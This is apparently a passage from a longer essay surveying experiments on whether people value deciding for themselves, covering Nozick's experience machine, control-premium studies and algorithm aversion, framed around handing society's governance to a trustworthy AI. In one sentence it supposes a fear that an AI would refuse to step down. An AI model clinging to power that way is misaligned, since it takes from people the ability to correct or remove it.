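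Nozick was arguing against hedonism about well-being, the view that how good a life is for the person living it depends only on its pleasures and pains. If hedonism is right, the experience machine offers the best life there is. Nozick expected most people to refuse it, and he concluded that they care about more than their experiences. They want to do things and not just seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality.

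The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, because most people wanting something does not prove that it is worth wanting. The inference is that so many people care about reality because reality is valuable. People's refusal to enter the machine no longer supports that conclusion if something else explains it just as well, such as a fear that the machine will break. Anyone who argues from people's unease about a perfect AI to the value of self-authorship is making the same kind of inference.

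Nozick also described a "result machine", which is closer to rule by AI than the experience machine is. It produces real results in the world, whichever ones its user would have produced. He still found it disturbing, because he thought such machines would live our lives for us. The later experiments used the experience machine, so they are better evidence of how well people stick to the assumptions of a thought experiment than of how much they would mind having results produced for them.

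### Refusing for reasons the case rules out

Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original case to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and asked them to explain their answers. Sixty-six of them, or 84%, chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that the case rules out. Typical examples of this "imaginative resistance" are worries that the machine will malfunction or fail to provide the promised bliss. Some students said they had responsibilities to others, though Nozick had told them to ignore these. Another 10% seemed to embellish the case, for instance by calling the machine scary or unnatural. (The encyclopedia objects that finding it unnatural is close to one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing, so it seems unfair to call this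 a mistake.)

If every student who resisted the case would otherwise have plugged in, refusals would fall from 66 of the 79 students to about 44, which is still a majority. If the embellishers would have plugged in as well, refusals would fall to about 37, just under half. Both figures may be too low, since some of these students might have refused anyway for other reasons. But people's written explanations are not always their real reasons, as Weijers acknowledges, so a student who wrote that reality matters may have refused out of worry about power cuts.

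Training in philosophy does not seem to help much. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality resisted the case or embellished it, compared with 39% of other people. One philosopher wrote of being unable to ignore a husband and son. The philosopher Ben Bramble argued in 2016 that the machine could not supply the pleasures of love and friendship, because AI was too primitive to imitate faces and conversation. That was a fair description of the technology at the time, but Nozick's machine supplies those pleasures by definition.

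Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, suggests why the rules of a thought experiment are so hard to follow. Intuitions come from quickly and unconsciously comparing a case with past experience. Philosophers leave out irrelevant details to avoid distracting people, but people unconsciously fill in details from the most similar real experience. If the case assumes something that nobody has ever encountered, those details may even contradict it.

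Nobody has lived under a perfect ruler, so the closest experiences people have are probably of software that crashes, officials who claimed to know best, and offers that were too good to be true. They have also seen films in which machines enslave people. Someone who draws on these to imagine a perfect AI will feel that it is dangerous even while agreeing that it isn't. This distrust may also be much harder to notice than a worry about malfunctions. For example, someone who asks "What if we changed our minds?" seems to be making a point about self-government, but may be afraid that the AI would refuse to step down.

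However, some answers that would be mistakes about Nozick's machine are legitimate when the question is about AI. Nozick asked only what would be best for the person plugging in, so a student who mentioned her duties was answering a different question. Self-authorship might matter for moral reasons as well as for people's well-being. Someone who says that a generation has no right to sign away its descendants' future is therefore still answering the question about AI, unless she is really worried about what the AI would do to them.

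### Attachment to the way things are

Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine thought experiment. He told students with no background in philosophy that they had been living in the machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. Each version of the question went to 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose to return to reality when they knew nothing about their real lives, 13% when their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when their real selves were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

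If people refused Nozick's machine because they valued reality, most of them should also have wanted to leave it, at least for a life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people were mainly attached to the life they already had, whether or not it was real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for existing arrangements status quo bias. In one experiment that Weijers describes, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered a free swap. Only about 10% accepted, though roughly half should have received the item they liked less. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

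His reversed cases still involve status quo bias, which now favours the machine, as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. Rowland also notes that far more students chose reality when it meant Monaco than when it meant prison. This is what we would expect if the students cared about both reality and pleasure, but gave pleasure more weight.

Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that people might be protecting their relationships, since anyone who unplugs loses everybody they know. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested the idea on American online workers. Of 140 people offered a place in a machine, 42% thought they should take it. Weijers told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already plugged into separate machines and would be permanently out of reach, and 68% of this group thought they should accept. Some apparently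 irrational attachment to the status quo may therefore be reasonable attachment to particular people.

Humans already make the large decisions, so a preference for the status quo favours human control. De Brigard's method suggests a way to test for this preference. Suppose people discovered that a trustworthy AI had secretly steered history for a thousand years, for good reasons, and that they could now switch it off. Anyone who would leave that AI running but would refuse to hand power to an AI today may be attached mainly to whatever arrangement exists.

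The effect could be large. Weijers cites research suggesting that people give a possible gain only about half the weight of an equal loss. Suppose self-authorship is worth 5 points to someone on the scale of 0 to 100. If she counts losses double, she will give up human control only for results more than 10 points better. But if an AI had always been in charge, she would sacrifice at most 2.5 points to take control from it. Someone relying on her answers would estimate the residue at 10 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second, when it is actually 5.

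Smith's point about relationships also applies here. People who imagine AI rule may imagine empty offices too, or neighbours who no longer need one another. Those are real losses, but an AI might govern without causing them, and the equal-outcomes comparison excludes them.

### Small changes to the case

Weijers tried to write as unbiased a version of the experience machine as possible. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and never noticed the switches between it and reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for good, and will not remember choosing. Readers say what would be best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else and assuming that the machine works perfectly. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original. Weijers attributes 16 points of the increase to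 removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving Boris a mixed past.

Rowland replied that this version makes the machine much more pleasant than reality, so someone who valued both pleasure and reality could still choose the machine. He rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 chose the real life, and most of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

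The design is very close to the equal-outcomes comparison, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks that people value reality for its own sake. The design has a flaw that Weijers calls the freebie problem, which Buscicchi (2021) discusses in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*. When two lives are equally happy, someone who chooses the real one gives up no happiness, so even a person who is almost certain that reality has no value of its own should choose it, just in case. Rowland also gave people no way to say that the lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

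The same flaw affects questions about AI. Suppose a man is 99% sure that self-authorship is worth nothing in itself, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth 5 points. On average he values it at 0.05 points, so he chooses human control if all else is equal. A woman who is certain that it is worth nothing, but still has a slight suspicion that the AI's chance of success is 0.699 rather than 0.70, will choose the same way. The equal-outcomes comparison is still the right way to define the residue, but it makes a poor survey question because the slightest doubt can decide the answer.

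In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people accepted Robert Nozick's experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would give them similarly pleasant experiences. Part of the resistance to the machine may come from the strangeness of its tanks and electrodes. But someone who takes the pill also gives up less because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she still perceives the real world. Similarly, some people might accept an AI that quietly corrected their governments' mistakes but reject one that issued orders from a palace. They might be reacting to the image of the palace or to a real difference in how much they would still decide.

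Most of these studies asked about one person's life, but Kelly Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides constant, heroin-like pleasure. Only 5.3% of the students agreed that this would be a good future to aim for. They may have found it boring or disgusting, and a question about everyone may prompt moral judgements as well as judgements about well-being. Moral judgements can affect answers even to questions that are not about morality. Buscicchi describes an experiment in which Sven Nyholm told students about two doctors with identical feelings, one working in a Red Cross hospital and the other in a Nazi death camp. On a seven-point scale, students' agreement that the doctor was happy averaged 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the death camp doctor. Someone who thinks that an AI has no right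 to rule may similarly judge that its subjects are miserable, regardless of how they are described.

### When a means becomes an end

If someone accepts that the AI is perfect and still wants humans to stay in control, her wish could be left over from a time when control was useful. Mill described how this happens in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money is worth only what it will buy, but people who have always needed it often come to want it for itself, and some would rather have it than spend it. Mill thought the same was true of power and fame, which attract people mainly because they help them get other things.

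Control over the future is a kind of power. People who lost control of their lives to others have usually suffered, so they had good reason to teach their children to keep control. Just as a miser might keep hoarding money he can no longer spend, people who first wanted control for protection could easily keep wanting it after the danger has passed.

The claim that the wish for human control is only distrust could be entirely true of where the wish came from, yet false of what sustains it. Perhaps nobody would have formed the wish in a world without danger. But if someone still wanted control after all her doubts about the AI had gone, distrust would not be what sustained her wish.

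She need not be making a mistake. Mill did not think it was generally an error to acquire new ends in this way. He thought life would offer few sources of happiness otherwise, and his main example was virtue, which people may first value for its results and later love for itself. Friendship can work the same way. A man might get to know his neighbour because she owns a car, and come to care about her whether or not she drives him anywhere. His affection is real even though it began with her usefulness to him. If self-authorship has come to matter to people in this way, it may now have final value even though it once had only instrumental value.

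But the miser on the island seems to be making a mistake that the man who loves his neighbour is not, perhaps because the neighbour has qualities worth caring about besides her car, whereas banknotes that buy nothing have none. Whether a supporter of human control is more like the miser or the man depends on what self-authorship offers besides protection. Donahue's moral record and Stilz's idea of a state as its citizens' creation are two possible answers. Mill would add a condition, because he thought that a love of money, power or fame often makes people harmful to others, while a love of virtue does not. By that standard, a love of control that left other people poor or sick would be hard to defend.

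If people would have come to want control even if it were not valuable for its own sake, their wanting it is weak evidence that it is. Matthew Silverstein made a broader argument of this kind about the experience machine in 2000. He claimed that pleasure shapes every desire people form, including the desire for reality, so their refusals to plug in do not count against hedonism. His argument depends on a strong theory of motivation, and the refusals are themselves evidence against that theory. Nozick held instead that people desire contact with reality because it is important, and that it would be important even if they did not desire it.

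### Imagining only the comforts

People can also depart from the scenario in ways that favour the AI. Someone asked to imagine a world run by a perfect AI may think of cured diseases and long holidays, and fill in the rest from her present life. In the world she imagines, she still argues about politics over dinner, and the arguments still make a difference. She says she would be happy there, but she has left people some control over the future, when she was asked to imagine them without it.

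The wording of a question can encourage this misreading. In an early version of the Boris case, Weijers wrote that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". He later wrote that it only felt as if they did. About 60% of people given the first wording thought Boris should plug in, compared with 55% of those given the second. The two groups took part in different years, so the wording may not explain the gap, but the first version lets people in the machine keep making autonomous decisions, which Nozick thought the machine prevented. Telling survey respondents that people will "still feel in charge" under an AI invites the same misreading.

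Other people accept the machine for reasons that have little to do with the choice itself. In Weijers's 2018 study, people who were more interested in virtual reality or had recently felt more depressed were more willing to plug in, though these links are tentative because he examined many possible influences at once. Similarly, someone may welcome an AI government because she likes new technology or is sick of politicians. Theoretical beliefs can also influence people's answers. Nozick asked readers who said they would plug in to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse, before they reasoned that only experiences could matter. Someone who believes that only results matter may reason her way out of an objection to AI rule in the same way, and her answer would then be of little use for testing that belief.

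### Designing a better question

A better question about AI could build on the Boris scenario. Imagine a distant planet whose people have spent half their history governing themselves and half under a trustworthy AI, with equally good results. They must now choose one arrangement permanently. Their jobs, friendships and local politics will be the same either way, but under the AI they will have no say in where their civilisation goes. The question has to state that loss plainly, or people will imagine that they still have a say.

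To avoid the freebie problem, researchers should make the AI's results better than the humans' by an amount that varies between groups of respondents, and let everyone answer that the two options are equally good. The size of the advantage at which people switch to the AI then indicates how much they value self-authorship. Researchers would also have to ask what chance of success people actually think the AI has, because someone who doubts the stated chance will seem to value self-authorship more than she does.

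Other versions should replace the AI with wise aliens or an unelected council of humans who are just as trustworthy. People who would give up the same benefits to avoid any of the three rulers probably object to not governing themselves, while people who turn down only the AI may just dislike machines.

Choosing for strangers weakens status quo bias, but it also removes people's attachment to their own institutions, which on Stilz's account is part of what makes those institutions valuable to them. Researchers would therefore also need to ask respondents about their own world. If people demanded far more to give up control of Earth than of the distant planet, the difference might reflect bias or the value of something they had helped to make. Experiments that offer real money for real decisions avoid imagined cases, but the decisions are much smaller.

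## Do people pay to decide for themselves when it gains them nothing?

Someone who says she would still want human control under a perfect AI may be wrong about her own reasons. If she gives up real money to make a decision herself, and deciding gains her nothing, that is better evidence than what she says. Economists call the money she gives up, beyond what deciding earns her, a control premium.

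It is hard to be sure that someone gains nothing by deciding for herself. A woman who won't let a friend drive her car may enjoy driving, think she drives better, or suspect that the friend has been drinking. Only her enjoyment would produce a control premium, because the other two reasons are about arriving safely. Everyday behaviour rarely shows which reason people have, so economists have designed games that measure or remove doubts about the other person.

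Researchers often use "intrinsic" for everything that deciding is worth apart from what gets decided, including the fun of choosing and the pleasure of feeling competent. Philosophers use the word more strictly and would count these as results of choosing. A control premium can therefore show that a wish to decide is not distrust without showing that deciding is valuable for its own sake.

### Putting a price on the right to decide

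Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, had people in Zurich, mostly students, play a game in pairs. One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can hand that right to the other, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and decides how much effort to put in. Effort is a number from 0 to 100 that equals the project's percentage chance of success, and more effort costs more.

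The principal doesn't know how hard the agent will work, so if she refuses to hand over the project, it might only mean that she expects him to be lazy. The experimenters therefore ask her for the lowest effort at which she would let him run it. He takes over if the effort he has secretly chosen is at least that high. Whatever she expects him to do, her best answer is the effort at which she doesn't mind which of them is in charge. If she asks for more, she may miss a handover she would have welcomed, and if she asks for less, she may get one she dislikes.

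In one of the ten games, the principal's favourite version pays her 220 points if it succeeds, and the agent's favourite pays her 190. She gets 100 if the project fails. Suppose she would put in an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points. She then has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, for an average of

0.6 × 184 + 0.4 × 64 = 136.

If the agent runs his favourite version with an effort of 40, she pays nothing for effort and has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100. Her average is

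0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136.

A principal who cared only about her average earnings would therefore hand over the decision if the agent's effort were at least 40. Suppose she instead demands at least 60, which would earn her an average of 154 points. She then values 136 points with herself in charge as much as 154 points with him in charge, so she would give up 18 points to keep the decision.

Averages can mislead, however, because the principal may dislike risk or care how much the agent earns. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's choices into two gambles, one with the payoffs from keeping control and one with the payoffs from giving it up on the worst terms she would accept. They asked for the smallest certain payment she would take instead of each gamble, without telling her where the gambles came from. Suppose she prices the first at 130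 points and the second at 150. She treated the two as equally good during the game, so the 20 points by which she prefers the second when neither involves control are her control premium.

On average, the 69 principals priced the gambles from giving up control 16.7% higher than the gambles from keeping it. This premium was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%. When the experimenters doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled, so people were not just paying a small fixed sum for the fun of playing.

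The premium was also higher when the two players' interests were closely aligned than when they conflicted. If distrust explained the premium, we would expect the opposite, since a principal has most reason to distrust an agent who gains at her expense. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable making decisions that also benefit someone else.

The experimenters tested several other explanations. People who were more afraid of losses did not have higher premiums. The principals also did not seem to believe that their involvement brought luck, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their winnings. The experiment's main weakness is that the game is complicated, and a principal who sets her minimum too high by mistake will seem to value control. To reduce such mistakes, the experimenters showed principals both gambles side by side and let them revise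 their choices. The size of the premium also depends on how it is measured. The gap is only 7.1% when calculated from average payoffs instead of the principals' own prices, so the experiment is better evidence that a premium exists than of how large it is.

### Replacing the other person with a bot

A principal might pay to keep control because she dislikes being subject to another person's decisions, because she enjoys having power over someone, or because she wants to carry out her own decision. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, call these motives independence, power and self-reliance. To separate the motives, they repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent.

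Some principals faced a person, as in Zurich, so all three motives could affect them. Others faced a bot, with no other person involved, which left only self-reliance. The rest faced a bot that made decisions on behalf of a person who had no say. These principals could have power over that person, but no human being could make decisions for them. The average premiums among the 274 principals, in points, were:

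| Who would decide instead | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A bot | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| A bot acting for a person | 42.4 | 31.4 |

The premium for keeping control rather than giving it to a bot measures self-reliance, and it was large in both countries. The value of power is the third row minus the second, about 6 points in France and −9 in Japan. The value of independence is the first row minus the third, about −1 in France and −12 in Japan. None of these four figures is clearly different from zero, so self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect.

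The bot had no will of its own and followed a rule that principals knew in advance, yet French principals gave up nearly as much to keep control from it as from a person. Japanese principals gave up twice as much. This counts against the view that the premium comes from not wanting a master. Suspicion of the other player's motives cannot explain it either, since the bot had no motives.

Making the bot more predictable did not reduce the premium. The first bot always picked the agent's favourite version of the project but chose its effort at random, so people might have been paying to avoid randomness. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with 172 more principals, some of whom faced a bot that chose the same effort 95% of the time.

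The result on independence is less secure. Each group in the main experiment had only 41 to 58 principals, few enough to miss a moderate effect, and the subtractions are valid only if the three motives add up. Ferreira and colleagues warn against concluding that people never care about power or independence. They note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found that independence did matter, and they suggest that power may be attractive mainly for the status and recognition it brings.

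### Are people just overconfident?

People may also keep control because they are overconfident. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) tested for this with a task that nobody could be good at. In some rounds, participants saw two coloured shapes and tried to pick the one that paid £10. There was no pattern to find, so they were right half the time and could expect £5 a round. In other rounds, they tried to avoid losing £10.

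After plenty of practice, the 50 participants could hand each choice to an adviser. The experimenters told them truthfully that the advisers were computer algorithms, and showed them each adviser's success rate and fee. For example, an adviser with an 80% success rate and no fee would earn them £8 on average. Handing over the choice was the better option in half of the rounds, but participants did so in only about 29% of all rounds. They kept the choice nearly half the time when the adviser was the better option, but handed it over only about 5% of the time when the adviser was the worse option.

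Participants were as likely to use an adviser as not when it was worth £8.15 a round on average. They could expect £5 by guessing, so their control premium was £3.15. The premium was £4.18 in the rounds where they could lose money.

Participants were slightly overconfident. On average they thought they had picked correctly 57% of the time, which would have made their own guesses worth about £5.70. After correcting for each person's estimate, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still found premiums of £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses, so overconfidence explains only about a fifth of the premium for gains and a smaller share of the premium for losses.

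Participants also judged quite accurately how often they had chosen correctly whether to use the adviser, which suggests they knew they were losing money. *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (2016), an earlier draft by the same team with different participants, reported an experiment in which people showed no overconfidence on average. Their premiums were still about £2.50 for gains and £2.90 for losses, even though they believed the advisers were other people.

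However, the study does not rule out distrust of the adviser. The experimenters had asked participants to look for rules, if there were any, that made some shapes better than others. Anyone who correctly concluded that there were none had good reason to wonder how an algorithm could be right 90% of the time. If they assumed that its real success rate was, say, 60%, refusing to pay for it was sensible. The experimenters asked participants how good they thought they were, but not whether they believed the figures about the advisers.

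### Choosing between equally good options

One way to rule out distrust is to make the competence and motives of whoever would otherwise choose irrelevant. If a diner likes the soup exactly as much as the salad, she'll enjoy her meal equally whether the waiter who picks between them is wise, careless or malicious. If she still pays to pick for herself, she can't be doing it to get a better meal.

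Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) based an experiment on this idea in *Choosing (not) to choose*. They used lotteries because it is easy to adjust a prize until a person likes two lotteries equally. Lottery A always gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600. Lottery B gave a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of a larger prize, which varied from 1,890 to 2,840 points.

Each participant first made ten choices between A and B. After each choice, a computer program adjusted the larger prize in B to reveal as much as possible about when she would switch from A to B. Someone who cared only about averages would switch at 2,100 points, where both lotteries average 1,350. Someone who disliked risk would need a larger prize to choose B. If a participant switches at 2,400, she considers A and that version of B equally good, even though B has the higher average.

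The program then offered her those two lotteries and asked who should choose between them. She could make the choice herself at a stated price, or let an anonymous participant choose for her at no cost. The other participant received a fixed payment, so they had nothing to gain by choosing badly. The price changed over ten rounds and was sometimes negative, meaning she would receive a bonus for making the choice herself. If she would pay 50 points to choose but not 70, her control premium is about 60.

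A person who cared only about the lotteries would never pay to choose, and would always choose for herself when offered a bonus for doing so. Of the 1,422 participants in the analysis, 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% had a premium of zero, and 27.1% would pay to have the other person choose. The average premium was 67 points, or 5.0% of the average value of lottery A.

That average combines people with opposite wishes. Those who would pay to choose had an average premium of 184 points, or 14% of the lottery's value, while those who would pay not to choose would give up an average of 119 points, or 9%. The median premium among all participants was only 12 points, or just under 1%, so the typical participant cared very little about choosing. About a quarter would pay at least 136 points, a tenth of the lottery's value, and this group accounts for most of the average.

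The average premium was worth less than seven pence, and people may be careless with such small sums. Freundt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Fribourg with much higher stakes. The average premium there was 43 points, which was not significantly different from the online result, though the median was zero.

### Could choosing still have been useful?

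The argument works only if participants liked the two lotteries equally. If the program got someone's switching point wrong, one lottery would be better for her, and she would have an ordinary reason to make the choice herself. Freundt and colleagues left out 370 people whose answers showed no switching point and checked the rest in several ways.

The best check is to look at the participants whose choices were highly consistent, about half of the total. The program's estimate of their switching prize was typically off by no more than about 13 points. They had a 50% chance of winning that prize, so an error of this size changes the lottery's average value by only 6 or 7 points. If the program's errors created the premium, it should be close to zero for this group, but it was 76 points, slightly higher than for everyone else.

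The researchers also used a standard model of attitudes to risk to estimate how much each person could still gain by choosing. For people who were at least moderately consistent, the gain was about 1% or less of the value they placed on the lottery. It was substantial only for the most inconsistent 4%. A 1% gain is still about as large as the median premium of 12 points, so it could perhaps explain why some people would pay a few points, but not why others would pay a hundred or more.

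Participants' choices provide another check on whether they were indifferent between the two lotteries. Of the 743 who ended up choosing for themselves, 49.3% took lottery A and 50.7% took B. People with no preference would be expected to split evenly, but an even split could also occur if half of them clearly preferred A and half clearly preferred B. Stronger evidence of indifference is that people whose version of B had a larger prize were no more likely to take it. This suggests that the larger prize only compensated them for their greater dislike of risk.

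Two further results are evidence against distrust as the motive. Participants who said they generally trusted other people would pay as much to choose as those who did not. People who said they were willing to take risks had higher premiums than cautious people, who should have paid more if they saw the other participant as a risk.

Putting a price on choosing also removes much of the problem with offering the choice for free, which is that people may take it on a slight suspicion that choosing might help. Nobody would give up a tenth of the lottery's value for that reason.

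### When the alternative is a coin toss

In a later version with 195 participants, people who did not want to choose could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of another person. The average premium fell from 67 points to 33. Among the highly consistent participants, it fell from 76 points to 15, which is too small to distinguish from zero with only 97 people.

People seem to have been paying in large part to avoid having another person decide for them. That conflicts with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that replacing a person with a bot made little difference in France and raised the premium in Japan. Different tasks may explain the conflict. The principals in that study had already planned a project and were paying to carry out their plan, whereas someone who picks between two equally good lotteries has no plan to protect. Without a plan, people may care less about self-reliance and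 more about independence.

It is also unclear whether a person who tosses a coin has given up her choice. She might see the toss as her own way of choosing, and so have no reason to pay to avoid it, or she might feel that she has lost control of what happens to her.

Another possible explanation is that participants saw the other person as little more than a random device. Some people like to let chance settle a difficult choice and others hate it, so some might have paid to avoid randomness and others to get it, without caring about autonomy at all. Freundt and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot show which explanation is right. But a dislike of randomness should also make people pay to avoid a coin, so it does not easily explain why they would pay twice as much to avoid a person.

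A capable AI would weigh reasons, unlike a coin or the bot in France and Japan, but it wouldn't be a person either. People may react to it more as they do to a person if they mainly object to someone else's judgement replacing their own, but they may mind it less if they object specifically to human beings having power over them.

### People who would rather not choose

In the main experiment by Freundt and colleagues, more than a quarter of participants would give up money to avoid choosing. This is hard to dismiss as confusion, since the share was still 22% among participants whose choices were highly consistent. The share was 31% when a coin flip would decide instead.

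Some people might want to avoid choosing because they find it tiring or expect to blame themselves if things go badly. Bartling and colleagues mention an experiment in which some people handed over the decision between a fair and an unfair division of money, even though they gained nothing materially. The researchers suggest that deciding may even have negative value when all the outcomes are unpleasant.

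Freundt and colleagues compared the premium with five standard survey measures, including how much control people feel they have over their lives and how much they say they want. None was significantly related to what people would pay. So people who tell a survey that control matters to them may not be willing to give up anything for it when it gains them nothing. Men had higher premiums than women on average, but most other personal characteristics explained little.

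The split also raises a problem that does not arise with lotteries. In the experiment, each person could choose whether to delegate without affecting anyone else. But humanity cannot both keep control of its future and hand it over. If people differ about this as much as they do about lotteries, any arrangement will either burden many people with control they don't want or take it away from many who want it.

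### From lotteries to humanity's future

For many people, then, the wish to decide is more than distrust. In the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, neither lottery was worse for the participant, so doubts about the other person's competence, reliability or motives could not justify paying any premium. This is good evidence about what people want, but it does not show that they are right to want it.

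Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the preference may be a learned habit. People who choose for themselves usually get things that suit them better, so they may come to find choosing rewarding even when it doesn't help. This resembles Mill's account of how people come to love money for itself, and it leaves open whether people who value choosing are more like the miser or the man who grows fond of his neighbour. If the reward is just a pleasant feeling, an AI could take charge of civilisation and still provide that feeling by leaving people plenty of other decisions.

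Another possibility is that choosing makes the result itself more valuable. Bartling and colleagues cite Nozick's idea that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans. Choosing would then be part of what makes a life meaningful, and a pleasant feeling could not replace it. But picking one of two equally good lotteries seems unlikely to give anyone's life much meaning, so if Nozick is right, these experiments probably miss most of the value of choosing.

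There is little reason to think that these percentages carry over to the earlier example, in which humans have a 70% chance of reaching a future worth 100 points. They could be too high or too low for it. If they did carry over, a premium of 5% would add 3.5 points to the value of human control, so people would switch to an AI once its chance of success passed 73.5%. A premium of 14% would raise that threshold to about 80%.

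These estimates may be too low because people in the experiments already make many decisions every day. Freundt and colleagues point out that if autonomy is like an ordinary good, each extra bit of it is worth less than the one before. Someone with plenty of food will pay little for another loaf of bread, but would pay much more if she were starving. Likewise, someone about to lose all influence over the future might pay far more than 5% to keep it.

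These premiums may be too high as estimates for political decisions, because the participants had complete control over their own choice, whereas a voter shares control with millions of others. If Ferreira and colleagues are right that people mainly want to carry out their own decisions, a vote gives them very little of what they want. Large political decisions also involve serious conflicts of interest, and the premium in Zurich was lowest where interests conflicted.

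The experiments also covered only people who already had a choice and had to decide whether to give it up. Freundt and colleagues note that someone might pay to keep a choice once she has been offered it, yet have been happier if another person had decided without asking her. The generation that decided whether to hand power to an AI would be in the same position as the participants, but its descendants would not, because they would grow up without ever having had the choice.

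## Do people still keep control when they know the AI is better?

An investor who turns down an AI that would earn her more money may want to make her own decisions, or she may doubt that the AI is better. Learning how well it performs should reduce her doubt but not her wish to decide. Several researchers have therefore told people how good an AI is, or varied its quality, before asking whether they would let it decide.

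### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on algorithms that outperform humans. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), Sunstein and Gaffe also describe a softer form, in which people prefer human decision-makers without clear evidence about which performs better. This preference may be reasonable, since people without that evidence have to guess.

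In 2018 Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl asked whether people are reluctant to delegate moral tasks to machines because they expect the machines to make errors. They concluded that neither trust in the machine nor its perceived usefulness explained the reluctance. Hüholt and Szech (2026) recount in *Trusting machines with morality* that observers in the study also disapproved, and rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to another person.

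However, someone who refuses to let an algorithm decide but happily lets a human expert do so isn't attached to making the decision herself, so researchers also need to know whether she would delegate to a person.

### When people know that the delegate is better

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with financial incentives, one about hiring and the other about forecasting. In each, they measured how willing the same participants were to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the delegates performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

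Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to make one's own decisions. Their participants were less willing to delegate to a person than to a machine, whereas distrust of machines should have made them more willing. Their reluctance must therefore have had a cause that applied to both.

But overconfidence, like a wish to decide, applies to both, since someone who overrates her own forecasts has less reason to use any delegate. The University of Cologne's *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence* describes research in which people working through images could pass any of them to an AI. They could have outperformed every other arrangement by delegating well, but they misjudged which images were hard. They did so even when they were trying to delegate well, so they were not just protecting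 their autonomy.

Participants may also not have believed what they were told about the delegates. Suppose a woman earns €10 for each correct forecast. She is right 60% of the time and the delegate is right 80% of the time, so forecasting for herself costs her €2 a round on average. If she knows both figures and still refuses to delegate, making the forecast herself must be worth at least €2 to her. But if she thinks that she is right 68% of the time and the delegate only 72%, she believes she is giving up 40 cents, and we can conclude only that forecasting is worth at least that much to her. These two fairly small errors would account for €1.60 of the €2 value she appeared to place on making the forecast herself.

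An earlier experiment by the same economists, *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (2024), suggests that people are reluctant partly because they don't know how well the algorithm performs. The experiment varied how much participants gained or lost by giving up control to an algorithm. Learning about its performance made them more willing to rely on it when giving up control was the more expensive option, but they still used it too little. The remaining reluctance could be a wish to decide for themselves, disbelief in what they learned about the algorithm, or both.

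Overconfidence probably doesn't explain all of it. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues corrected for overconfidence in their guessing game, most of the control premium remained. But their game was pure chance, and people may overrate themselves much more when judging job applicants. The Berlin experiments are good evidence against a special distrust of AI, and weaker evidence that people keep control because they want autonomy.

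It is also unclear why participants preferred the AI to the human. They may have objected less to a machine deciding for them than to another person doing so, which would fit the finding that people pay less to avoid a coin toss than to avoid a human chooser. Or they may have expected the AI to do the job better.

### Handing over a moral decision

Experimenters can score hiring decisions and forecasts as better or worse. Hüholt and Szech instead studied a moral decision with no agreed answer, in two experiments with 5,639 participants. The default was a $5 donation that would buy one child a mosquito net, and the alternative was a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A supplements. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision to an AI or, in other groups, to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn which charity received the money.

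In the first experiment, with 800 people in Karlsruhe, mostly students, the researchers paid out one in ten of the chosen donations. About 17% of participants delegated when the delegate was an AI, compared with 7% when it was a person. In the second experiment, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% for an AI and 18% for a person.

Most people therefore kept the decision. This is little evidence that they valued deciding for themselves, because Hüholt and Szech deliberately withheld information about how good the AI was, and participants may have refused to hand over the decision out of ordinary distrust.

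In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person. They had no evidence that the AI would decide better, and it was in fact a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves.

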